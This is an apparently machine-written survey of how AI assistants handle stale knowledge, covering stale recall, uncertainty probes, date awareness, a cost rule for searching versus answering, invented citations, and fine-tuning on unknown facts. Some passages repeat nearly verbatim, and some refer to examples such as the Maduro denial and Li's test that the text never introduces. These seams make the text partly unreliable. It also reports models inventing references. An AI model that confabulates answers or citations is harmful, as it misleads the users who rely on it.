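An assistant might be less sure of its stale answers, which would help it recognise them without looking anything up. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They wrote 3,511 queries about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year from 2010 to 2026, and checked the answers against dated records in Wikidata, a public database.

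The main distinction is between stale answers and confabulations. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. When asked the same about the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named Bilić, who is not in the club's record. Slaven Bilić once coached Lokomotiv Moscow, so the model may have confused the two clubs. A stale answer at least shows that the model had learned something true about the subject.

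Elbadry and colleagues define "stale recall" more narrowly than usual, as an answer naming someone who had already left the post before the model's cutoff, as Tuchel had. They separately count answers naming someone who held the post at the cutoff and lost it afterwards. Together, the six small models gave 454 answers of the first kind and 396 of the second. They also gave 2,139 confabulations about changed facts, about two and a half times as many as both kinds of stale answer combined, so most of their wrong answers about changed facts were invented rather than outdated.

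Elbadry and colleagues compare methods of detecting changed facts by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each method gives every fact a score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fact that has changed since the cutoff scores higher than a randomly chosen fact that hasn't. A method that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

Measures of uncertainty were barely better than guessing, with average scores between 0.49 and 0.57. One was entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many. Another sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether they agreed. That method fails on stale answers because the model tends to repeat the same outdated name.

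The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer. They trained it on examples labelled as changed or unchanged. On facts it had not seen, the probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model.

Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulations, so the models were on average less certain when they were wrong. Uncertainty is therefore still useful, but the near-chance AUROC shows that it can't reliably indicate whether a fact has changed. A model can be just as unsure about an unchanged fact that it never learned properly, and these models gave many wrong answers about unchanged facts.

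The averages also hide a large overlap in entropy between stale and correct answers. When Elbadry and colleagues set a filter to flag answers above the 80th percentile of entropy, it missed 55% of the stale recalls, and 31% of the stale recalls had lower entropy than the median correct answer. An entropy filter will catch some stale answers and a larger share of confabulations, but developers can't rely on it to decide when an assistant should search.

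### What the probe can be reading

The weights cannot contain an event that happened after the training data ended, so the probe can at best estimate how likely a change is. The model may have learned that coaches leave more often than company chairs, that a prime minister was already unpopular, or that several names could fit the same post. Elbadry and colleagues favour the last explanation. When they artificially strengthened the signal that distinguishes outdated answers from correct ones, the outdated name became less probable and rival names generally became more probable.

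The year in the prompt is a simpler clue, because questions about 2026 are more likely to concern changed facts than questions about 2015. To reduce this effect, the researchers kept only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the probe's score by 0.07 on average. The year is still a clue within that range, although they consider the problem solved. If office holders serve four years on average, the chance that an office has changed hands since Llama 2's cutoff in September 2022 is about 35% by mid-2024 and 61% by mid-2026. If the test had equal numbers of such questions for each year from 2023 to 2026, the year alone would give an AUROC of about 0.69.

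That is well short of the 0.95 that the probe reached on Llama 2, so the year cannot be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. The three models with the earliest cutoffs, which leave the widest range of years, have the highest scores (0.93 to 0.95), while the three with a cutoff of June 2024 score 0.83 to 0.85. The newer models also have fewer changed facts, which could also explain the difference. The comparison did not include a method that used only the year and the kind of office, which would have shown how much the model's internal numbers add.

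Elbadry and colleagues offer another experiment as proof that the probe reads a model's own knowledge. They took facts that changed between the cutoffs of two models and asked both models the same questions. In 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons, the probe's score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff, whose training data ended before the change. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. A probe that had only learned which years come after its model's cutoff could produce at least part of this result. A stricter test would compare changed and unchanged facts about the same kind of office in the same year within one model.

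The labels depend on a single cutoff for each model. For Llama 3.1 8B it is December 2023, nine months later than the date from the news questions. If an office changed hands in mid-2023, the study counts the fact as unchanged since the cutoff, even though the model may never have learned about the new holder. The probe also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which providers of closed models don't give outside developers. The probe is promising as an estimate of risk, but it has only been tested on small models and four kinds of fact.

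### Teaching a model the date

To judge how old its knowledge is, an assistant needs to know today's date as well as its cutoff. Without help, it will usually assume that it is still the time of its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model gives when asked comes mainly from fine-tuning on example answers. Before fine-tuning, the open model OLMo 2 gave different years for different wordings of the question. Afterwards it consistently gave 2023, the most frequent year in the examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples, it gave 2223. A developer who reuses old examples may therefore train a new model to give an outdated year.

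The usual remedy is to put the date in the system prompt. In a test of this with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250, an ordinary fine-tuned version of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave the right year 50.7% of the time. A version whose fine-tuning examples all included the year in a system prompt was right 94.6% of the time. Although the year in those examples was always 2023, the model had learned to read the year from the prompt rather than repeat a fixed answer.

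A model that states the year correctly may still not act on it. In the grammar test, the same model switched from past to present or future tense at the right year in only 1.7% of cases. A model told that it is 2041 may say so when asked but still write about 2035 as the future. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3.5-9B got the tense right for 1.1% of the years and Qwen3.5-27B, the best of those tested, for 53.3%, although both stated the year correctly every time. Most of the years tested are decades from the training data, so the test is much harder than an assistant's normal situation. For 2029, one of the nearer years, the small OLMo model got both the year and the tense right.

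Training on dated text works at an earlier stage. If each document carries its date, the model can learn that one prime minister belongs with 2019 and another with 2023, instead of reconciling contradictory claims. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2022 work by Dhingra and colleagues along these lines. The order of the text also matters. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model placed the present in 2022 after the first stage of pretraining, on a large web collection, and in 2024 after a second stage on a smaller, selected collection.

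Developers can also fine-tune a model to prefer the latest answer it knows. *Set the Clock* (2024) was an early proposal for this kind of temporal alignment. The idea makes sense because the weights often hold several answers from different periods, and old copies of web pages can make an outdated one the most probable. In Elbadry and colleagues' test, models named a former holder in 1,903 answers even though the correct one had taken over before the cutoff. For example, one model said that Toshiba owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. If the weights also contain the right name, fine-tuning might bring it out without a search, but it can't help when the change happened after the cutoff.

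Later attempts show that it is hard to change both the year a model gives and the year its verb tenses imply. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on examples with altered years, all eight gave roughly the intended year, but only one matched it in the grammar test. They also edited the weights directly, changing the links between years and verb tenses. This brought the year implied by the tenses to within six years of the target in every case, but the models still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. For an assistant, the most practical combination is to include the date in the fine-tuning examples and supply the real date in every conversation.

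### Preparing a model for events after its cutoff

An assistant that has the current date can still mishandle questions about events missing from its training data. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked when George Foreman died, might say he is still alive as of 2025. The boxer died in March 2025. The reply is reasonable given the training data, but it is a bad answer because the user's question is itself evidence that he has died. The model should treat its lack of any record of a recent death as uninformative, because it would have no record whether or not the death had occurred.

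Models differ widely in how often their answers acknowledge this gap. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. After the last drop in each model's knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 95%, gpt-oss-120b 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. Gemini and Gemma both come from Google, so company policy alone does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that smaller models are more likely to make up answers about recent events.

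A model loses little by declining to answer questions about events after its cutoff. One model that usually attempted an answer got full marks on only 20 of 252 such questions, and the researchers put these down to lucky guesses or marking errors. But a model that treats 2021 as its cutoff when the real cutoff is 2023 may refuse questions that it could answer.

Developers seldom publish the examples they use to train this behaviour, but the requirements are fairly clear. Some examples should contain questions about real events from after the cutoff. The model should respond that the event is later than its training data, neither confirm nor deny it, and call a search tool if there is one. Other examples should contain questions about invented events, so that the model doesn't learn to accept every premise. Without a tool, the model can't tell the real events from the invented ones, so it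 should respond to both in the same way. A third group should cover the period before the cutoff, with questions about well-known events, which the model should answer directly, and false claims, which it should correct. Developers have to sort the examples by the effective cutoff, because rewarding a confident answer about an event between the effective and stated cutoffs teaches the model to state something it may never have learned.

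## Deciding which questions call for which source

Outdated information is only one reason an answer from memory can be wrong. The model may never have learned the fact, the question may require an exact number, or the answer may exist only in the user's calendar. Before developers write training examples, they have to sort questions by what a good answer requires and decide how sure the model must be to answer without looking anything up.

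### Six kinds of question

A model should answer from memory when the answer is stable and well known. For example, many texts explain why the sky is blue, and the explanation has stayed the same throughout the training data. Questions about past periods also belong in this group. The office of British prime minister changes hands, but the answer to "Who was the British prime minister in 1985?" will stay the same.

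A model can reasonably answer questions about slowly changing facts from memory when changes are known well in advance. The European Union, for example, has had 27 members since the United Kingdom left in 2020. A country takes years to join or leave, so the training data would probably mention a coming change. Memory is less reliable for facts that change without warning. In its system prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model to direct people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of NEDA's, which no longer works. Old web pages presumably still recommend NEDA's helpline, and somebody in distress who calls it will reach nobody. A developer can put a few such corrections in the system prompt. For other facts that may have changed, the assistant should search if an outdated answer could do harm, and otherwise say how recent its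 information is.

Questions about fast-changing facts call for a tool. An assistant may know from training what the weather in Glasgow is usually like in October, but not whether it is raining there now. Even an ordinary web page may be too old to answer that, but OpenAI's web search can draw on live feeds for weather, sport and finance. It also has a setting that restricts it to stored copies of pages, which are enough for facts that don't change. OpenAI's example for that setting is a question about when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public.

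Long arithmetic, counts, verbatim quotations, citations and identifiers such as a book's ISBN must be exactly right. The assistant should calculate the answer with a program or copy it from a text.

Some questions depend on information private to the user. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), a published system prompt, gives the example "did my team win last night". The assistant first has to find out which team the user supports, perhaps from saved preferences or past conversations, and then fetch the score. If no tool can identify the team, the assistant should ask rather than guess from the user's city, even though that guess would often be right.

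Some questions are unanswerable. Nobody recorded Shakespeare's last words, so the assistant should say that no record exists. A search is worthwhile only if somebody may have found new evidence. Other questions have no answer because they assume something false. If a user asks why Einstein turned down his second Nobel Prize, the assistant should say that he won only one.

Many questions combine several kinds of information. To answer "How old is the president of France?", a model needs the president's name, which may have changed, their date of birth, which is fixed, and today's date, which should be in the context. It then has to calculate the age from the two dates. A model that treats the whole question as stable because it knows the birth date could give the age of a former president. Developers therefore get better results when they classify each part of a question separately instead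 of the question as a whole.

### An expected-cost rule

The kind of question suggests where to look, but it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it skips a search. One way to decide is to give each outcome a cost and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The numbers here are an illustration, and a real developer would have to choose their own. A wrong answer costs 10, a search costs 0.5 (for the delay and the fee), and an abstention costs 2. Let p be the chance that the model is right from memory and q the chance that it is right after a search. The expected costs are:

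- answering from memory: 10(1 − p)
- searching and then answering: 0.5 + 10(1 − q)
- abstaining: 2

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10, a search as a loss of 0.5, and declining to answer as a loss of 2. If p is the probability that an answer from memory is right and q is the probability that an answer after a search is right, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) from memory and 0.5 + 10(1 − q) with a search. When q is 0.97, the expected loss with a search is 0.8, so answering from memory is better if p is above 0.92. In general, memory is better when p is greater than q − 0.05, where 0.05 is the loss from a search divided by the loss from a wrong answer. A model with no tools should answer when 10(1 − p) is less than 2, which means when p is above 0.8.

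If a model has a 0.95 chance of recalling a stable fact correctly, the expected loss is 0.5 for answering from memory and 0.8 for searching, so it should answer from memory. Suppose the model has the same 0.95 chance of having learned the right name for an office holder, but 18 months have passed and holders serve four years on average. The chance that this person is still in office is about 0.69, so the chance that the answer is right today is 0.95 × 0.69, or about 0.66. The expected loss for answering from memory is now 3.4, so the model should search. The model may be equally confident in both memories, so a rule based only on that confidence would treat the two questions alike.

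The same calculation separates stable facts from changing ones. With recall at 0.95, p stays above 0.92 only while the chance that the fact is still true exceeds about 0.97. For offices that change hands every four years, that chance falls below this level less than seven weeks after the model's effective cutoff. Most models are released later than that, so an assistant with a search tool should almost never name a current office holder from memory alone. Eighteen months after the cutoff, memory is good enough only for facts that last about 47 years or more on average. Most national capitals easily last that long, but most company headquarters probably don't.

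Without a search tool, the office-holder question has p = 0.66, which is below 0.8, so under the rule the model should abstain. But it could instead give the name and say when its information dates from. Suppose an outdated name with a clear date carries a penalty of 2, the same as an abstention, because the user knows to check it. The 5% chance that the name was never right adds 0.5 to the expected penalty, and the 29% chance that it was right but is now outdated adds about 0.6. The total of 1.1 is higher than the penalty for a search but lower than the 2 for abstaining.

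The thresholds depend heavily on the penalty for a wrong answer. This table keeps the penalty for a search at 0.5, the penalty for an abstention at 2, and q at 0.97 in the second column.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Memory beats search when p exceeds | Memory beats abstaining when p exceeds | Search beats abstaining when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | any value | any value |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
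| 100 | 0.965 | 0.98 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.9695 | 0.998 | 0.9985 |

The bottom row resembles a question about a child's dose of medicine. A model that is right 99% of the time should not answer from memory, and a search that is right 97% of the time isn't good enough either. Anthropic's rule against giving such doses from memory is consistent with this. The rule also raises q, because Claude has to ask for the child's age and weight if the user gives neither, and check the product's label against an official copy. The top row is closer to a pub argument about which of two actors was in a film, where a quick guess does little harm and a refusal is more annoying than a mistake.

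The formula for searching assumes that the model always answers afterwards, but a sensible assistant will abstain if the search finds nothing. This makes searching worthwhile in some cases where it will probably fail. Suppose a search for a private person's middle name has a 30% chance of finding it and otherwise finds nothing. Searching first then has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.9, slightly less than the loss of 2 from abstaining at once. But if there is a 5% chance of finding somebody else with the same name and believing it, and a 65% chance of finding nothing, the expected loss rises to 2.3, so for obscure people a small risk of mistaken identity is enough to make searching worse than abstaining.

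The arithmetic is simple, but p and q are hard to estimate. They also tend to be low for the same questions, because a fact that few texts mention is hard both to remember and to find. A developer who measures q on popular questions and applies it to obscure ones will expect too much from search.

### Why exact answers fail from memory

A model can explain a book well and still get its ISBN wrong, because there are many good ways to explain a book but a particular edition has only one ISBN. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the answer. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit identifier right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole identifier right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. That is below the 0.92 needed to skip a search in the example above. For a 40-word quotation, the same accuracy per word gives a chance of 0.67.

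A book's fame does little to help a model recall its ISBN, because few texts about the book include it, just as few texts about a famous bridge give its opening year. With quotations, the wrong version may also be the popular one. "Elementary, my dear Watson" appears in none of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, but the phrase is so common that a model is likely to assign it a high probability.

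References are especially easy for a model to invent because they have a regular form. A model learns from millions of examples which researchers work on a subject, which journals publish them and how the titles of their papers tend to sound. It can combine these into a reference in which every part looks right. Unless the model has memorized a particular reference, it may assign about the same probability to the real one as to a plausible invented one.

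In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders and checked all 176 references. Thirty-five (20%) cited works that don't exist. Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained errors, most often in the DOI, the identifier that leads to an article online. That left 77 references (44%) that were both real and correct.

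GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, which has an enormous literature, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Familiar subjects reduce invention, but 6% is still high for references, which readers expect to be able to look up. At that rate, a review with 20 references would have about a 70% chance of including at least one that was invented. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and newer models may do better, so the exact rates are less useful than the difference between familiar and less familiar subjects.

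Expert reviewers can also miss invented references. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI research. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and only about 1% of accepted papers were affected. Still, each paper had several expert reviewers, and an ordinary user is even less likely to catch a false reference by reading it.

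Models can miscount letters because they receive a word as one or a few tokens, which don't directly show its spelling. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model has to recall how the tokens are spelled and then count. It can write out the letters one by one or run a short program, which is more reliable for anything long. The same methods help with counting the names in a document that the user has pasted in, since a model can miscount even when the whole document is in its context.

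For all of these questions, the assistant should find the exact string and copy it, opening the article's record for a DOI and the original text for a quotation. With OpenAI's web search, each citation comes with a separate record of the page's address, its title and where the citation belongs in the answer. Because the address comes from the search results, the page should at least exist, but the developer still has to test whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

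### The rules developers publish

Developers' published rules range from general statements about honesty to instructions for particular products. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This would rule out the flat denial of Maduro's capture, but it leaves open whether the model should have searched or said it was unsure.

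OpenAI's Model Spec is similarly general on this subject. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI lists giving users the information they need to make their own decisions as one way to limit the damage from an assistant's errors. According to OpenAI's release notes, the 18 August 2026 update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes apply to unanswerable questions. An assistant asked why Einstein turned down his second Nobel Prize has to notice that he never won one, and it has to avoid claiming that it checked a source when it had no tool to do so. OpenAI presents the Spec partly as a target, so a rule in it is not evidence that ChatGPT already behaves that way.

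Anthropic's system prompts are much more specific. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives a reliable cutoff of the end of May 2026 and asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from today. Such a person would explain photosynthesis without hesitation but would be careful about naming current office holders, which is Anthropic's example of information that may be outdated. Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff if it can't verify them. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a prompt from May, contains almost the same rule with a cutoff of January 2026. It doesn't contain the separate rule about children's medicine, a subject where mistakes are unusually harmful, that Anthropic had added to the prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 by November.

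If a user asks about message limits or prices for a Claude subscription, Anthropic wants the model to say that it doesn't know and to point to the support site. The model may well have learned an answer in training, but prices change, and the customer will hold Anthropic to whatever its assistant says. In terms of the cost rule, Anthropic has decided in advance that p is too low for these questions, so the model doesn't have to judge each one.

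Claude Opus 4.7 sees only part of its list of tools. For questions about a user's private information, Anthropic tells it to "treat tool_search as free" and to search for other tools before claiming that something is unavailable. This is reasonable because an unnecessary search does little harm, while an unnecessary "I can't see your calendar" frustrates the user. Treating the calls that follow as free would be unwise, since some of them send emails or read personal files.

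The published prompts are for chats with web search turned off, so they mostly describe what the assistant should do when it can't search. A developer can copy those instructions almost word for word, but will have to write the rule for searching with little help from the prompts.

OpenAI's web search guide mostly leaves the model to decide when to search. In the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two interfaces for developers, the model decides from the content of the prompt whether to search. In the older one, Chat Completions, the search model always searches before it answers. The same question about the colour of the sky can therefore trigger a search in one product but not in another, depending on which interface the developers chose.

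The guide is more detailed about how much to search. OpenAI recommends a quick lookup for a single fact and a reasoning model for a question that needs several sources, because the model can refine its searches as it reads. In October 2026, an earlier copy of the guide also described deep research, which can draw on hundreds of sources and run for several minutes. In the cost rule, each option corresponds to a different pair of values for search cost and q. A developer might use a slow search for a question about drug interactions and a fast one to find out which film won an Oscar.

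### Searching every time or trusting memory first

If searching usually gives the better answer, a developer could have the assistant search every time. The main argument for this is that it removes a decision the model can get wrong. ChatGPT had a search engine available when it denied Maduro's capture, and an assistant that always searched would at least have had the news in its context. Using the illustrative figures, skipping the search gains 0.3 for the stable fact and loses 2.6 for the office holder. A model that answers both kinds of question from memory therefore comes out ahead only if fewer than about one in ten are about changing facts. A model that often mistakes changing facts for stable ones would do better to search every time.

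Users can also check an answer that comes with sources. OpenAI requires developers who display web results to show prominent, clickable citations, and lets them list every page the model consulted, which is often more than it cites. Answers from memory lack such citations because the model can't identify which training text a fact came from. But a citation reduces the harm from a mistake only if somebody follows it, and few people will do that for a question they consider trivial.

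Trying memory first can avoid the delay of a search. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the default thinking time of ChatGPT's reasoning model because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. That decision was about thinking rather than searching, but a user waiting for an answer won't notice the difference. A search also takes up space in the context window. OpenAI's web search limits the context to 128,000 tokens even when the model can otherwise accept more, which may be a problem for an assistant working through a long contract.

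Searching can also expose private information, and a larger budget doesn't solve that problem. Suppose a manager pastes in a draft dismissal letter and asks how much notice the law requires. A careless query could send the employee's name and the reason for the dismissal to a search company. The assistant should search only for the notice period that applies to the employee's country and length of service. Restricting the tool to stored pages may avoid a visit to an outside website, but the search provider still receives the query. Even without a name, a query may reveal more than some users want, for example when a patient asks about a diagnosis.

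The other risk is that a search returns poor pages. If q falls from 0.97 to 0.90, the expected loss from searching rises from 0.8 to 1.5, and memory is the better choice whenever p exceeds 0.85. Needless tool calls can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Developers can raise q by choosing which sites the tool searches. OpenAI lets them allow or block up to 100 domains, and its example for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide allows only five medical sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization. This works well for an assistant with a narrow subject, but nobody can write such a list for a general assistant, whose users may ask about anything from semaglutide to a local bus strike.

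The argument for always searching is strongest where most questions concern changing or exact facts. An assistant for a tax office should search its own collection of current rules every time, because thresholds and deadlines change each year and the collection is small enough to keep accurate. A writing assistant that searched before suggesting a synonym would be slower and no better. A general assistant gets both kinds of request, so it can reasonably search by default for anything that may have changed or has to be exact, and use memory for explanations and well-known stable facts. When it can't tell whether a fact is stable, it should search, because an unnecessary search usually does much less harm than an outdated answer.

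## Measuring what a model knows and fine-tuning on the result

To apply the cost rule to training data, a developer needs to know, for each question, the chance p that the model answers correctly from memory. Because p differs between models, the same example can help one model and harm another. In Li's test, a 7-billion-parameter model could name the composer of *Giselle* and a half-billion-parameter model could not. Training on the answer "Adolphe Adam" would give the larger model practice in recalling a fact it has stored, but would give the smaller one practice in answering without knowing.

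### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the problem in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarised. He compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure that reads answers from the graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, the example answer "sci-fi" trains the model to give answers that are in the graph. If it doesn't contain the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, the example answer "Solo" trains the model to answer even when the fact is missing. Both answers are correct, so the people who write and check the examples can't tell that one of them is harmful.

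The opposite mistake is to train a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has, which teaches it to withhold. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes how a developer can make both mistakes by fine-tuning a small model on ChatGPT's answers. The small model learns to make things up when it is trained on facts that only ChatGPT has, and it learns to withhold facts it does have when ChatGPT abstained on them.

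Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning for questions of this kind, because they don't know what the model knows. But they can estimate what it knows by asking it the questions before they write the answers. A reader of his post also objected that if fine-tuning updates all the weights, it might add the missing fact, as pretraining does.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

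Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They took short factual questions generated from Wikidata and collected 170 answers to each. The answers came from ten different prompts, with one most-probable answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

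- **Highly known** (24%): the most probable answer was right with every prompt.
- **Maybe known** (23%): it was right with some prompts.
- **Weakly known** (17%): it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- **Unknown** (36%): no answer was right.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. With longer training, the model learned the unknown examples too, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many of them it had learned.

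The next table shows the accuracy of models that Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned on only one group.

| Fine-tuned on | All test questions, at the best point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

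The bottom row answers the objection about updating all the weights. Fine-tuning can add missing facts, but after 50 passes the model got nearly half of its best-known facts wrong. The top two rows show that training on examples the model only sometimes gets right worked better than training on examples it always gets right, and raised its recall of other half-known facts from 60% to 70%.

The damage extended to types of question not in the fine-tuning data. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence for Schulman's explanation that the model had learned to answer without a basis for its answers. They tested only one model, and it always had to answer.

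Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage on newer models but found a different main cause. They fine-tuned three open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from 93% to 78%, but it held steady when they left out the unknown facts.

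They then taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the model's score on real places fell by 39 percentage points after training on the name-like ones and by at most 4 after training on the codes. Both sets trained the model to answer questions about places it had never heard of, so if that were the main cause of the drop, the two sets should have done similar damage.

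The researchers think this happens because the language model finds a fact through its internal representation of the subject, and similar names have similar representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. In their mathematical model of this process, the disturbance to a stored fact grows with η√(S/d), where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the stored subject and every new one. The language model forgets the fact if the disturbance exceeds the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer.

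For a fixed number of new facts, the formula correctly ranks the kinds of name by how much forgetting they cause. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting rose from 2.1 points for random codes to 10.3 for name-like places, and two intermediate kinds of name fell between them. But the formula shouldn't be used to predict the amount of forgetting. The measured similarity to real cities was 0.45 for codes and 0.71 for name-like places. If those numbers were the overlaps in the formula, a million codes would cause more forgetting than 10,000 name-like places, but they caused less. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative.

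This revises Schulman's argument without refuting it. Kaplan and colleagues measured how often a model loses facts it had, but Schulman was also concerned with how a model responds when it never had the fact. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested this more directly by giving three models questions that contradict common sense and telling them they could refuse. Fine-tuning on answers alone reduced the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 10% to 2%, and that of a 13-billion-parameter model from 24% to 6%, as Schulman would predict. But it raised the rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 9% to 18%. The same pattern appeared in two other sets of unanswerable questions, so this kind of fine-tuning probably does make some models refuse less, but not all.

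The two explanations call for different remedies. To prevent forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. They then continued training on both known and unknown facts, while penalising the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. This method, called self-distillation, cut forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all the unknown facts. A developer who doesn't want to add facts can train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Trained this way, the model learned the format of the task but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% of the known ones. Both methods also reduced forgetting on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Neither method teaches a model to say that it doesn't know, so the developer still needs examples of abstention on questions the model can't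 answer.

### Labelling questions by solve rate

The usual way to find those questions is to measure the model's solve rate, which is the share of its sampled answers that are right without tools. A developer can turn solve rates into training labels as follows:

1. Ask the model the question K times without tools, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Grade each answer against an answer key.
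3. Divide the number of right answers by K to get the solve rate.
4. If the solve rate reaches a chosen threshold, label the question "answer".
5. If it doesn't, repeat the test with the search tool. Label the question "look up" if the model now reaches the threshold, and "abstain" if it still fails.

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the first four steps to produce yes-or-no labels for training a model to decide when to search. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends the idea to models that receive retrieved text. The training target is the correct answer if the model can give it, and a refusal if it can't, even with the retrieved text.

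The solve rate estimates p in the cost rule, and the result of step 5 estimates q, the chance of being right after a search. The costs then determine the threshold. With no tool, answering is better than abstaining when p is above 1 minus the ratio of the cost of an abstention to the cost of a wrong answer, so a threshold of 0.5 is right only if a wrong answer costs exactly twice as much as an abstention. With the earlier illustrative costs, the threshold should be 0.8 without a search tool and 0.92 with one.

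Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 7 of 10 samples. Its estimated solve rate is 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so the threshold of 0.5 is only 1.4 standard errors away. If the true solve rate were exactly 0.5, the model would still get seven or more right 17% of the time. If the true rate were 0.4, it would reach the threshold, with five or more right, 37% of the time. With 40 samples, it would reach the threshold about 13% of the time.

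Putting a question on the wrong side of the threshold does little harm if its solve rate p is close to the threshold. If the penalty is 4 for a wrong answer and 2 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.5, and answering a question with p = 0.4 has an expected penalty of 2.4 instead of 2. High thresholds are harder to apply with few samples. A model with a true solve rate of 0.8 on a question gets ten out of ten 11% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't establish that p is above 0.92. A sensible compromise is to start with ten samples per question and take more only when the result is close to the threshold.

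In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 samples per question for maths problems, which brings the standard error below 0.02. That many samples is practical for a test set but not for a large training set. Even at 170 answers per question, Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers. They also found that using fewer than ten different prompts put more questions that the model could answer in the unknown group.

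Noise also distorts comparisons that reuse the labels. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues called a problem simple if a model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools. On these problems, GPT-5.2 scored 99% without tools and 95% with them, and Gemini 3 scored 98% and 86%. They appear to have used the same eight attempts to choose the problems and to calculate the score without tools. This raises the score without tools, because problems the model solved by luck count as simple, so part of the apparent harm from tools may come from the selection. A developer can avoid this bias by sorting questions with one batch of samples and measuring accuracy with another.

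### How grading corrupts the labels

More samples reduce random error, but they don't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. Lin and colleagues count an answer as right if it contains the text of the correct answer. They chose this lenient rule to test whether the model could solve the problem, not whether it used a particular format. The rule accepts "the city of Paris" for "Paris", but it also accepts "Nigeria" for "Niger" and "either Paris or Lyon" for "Paris". The developer would then train the model to answer from memory on questions it gets wrong or is undecided about. Exact matching has the opposite problem of rejecting correct answers, such as "USA" when the key has "United States". A second model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the developer should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

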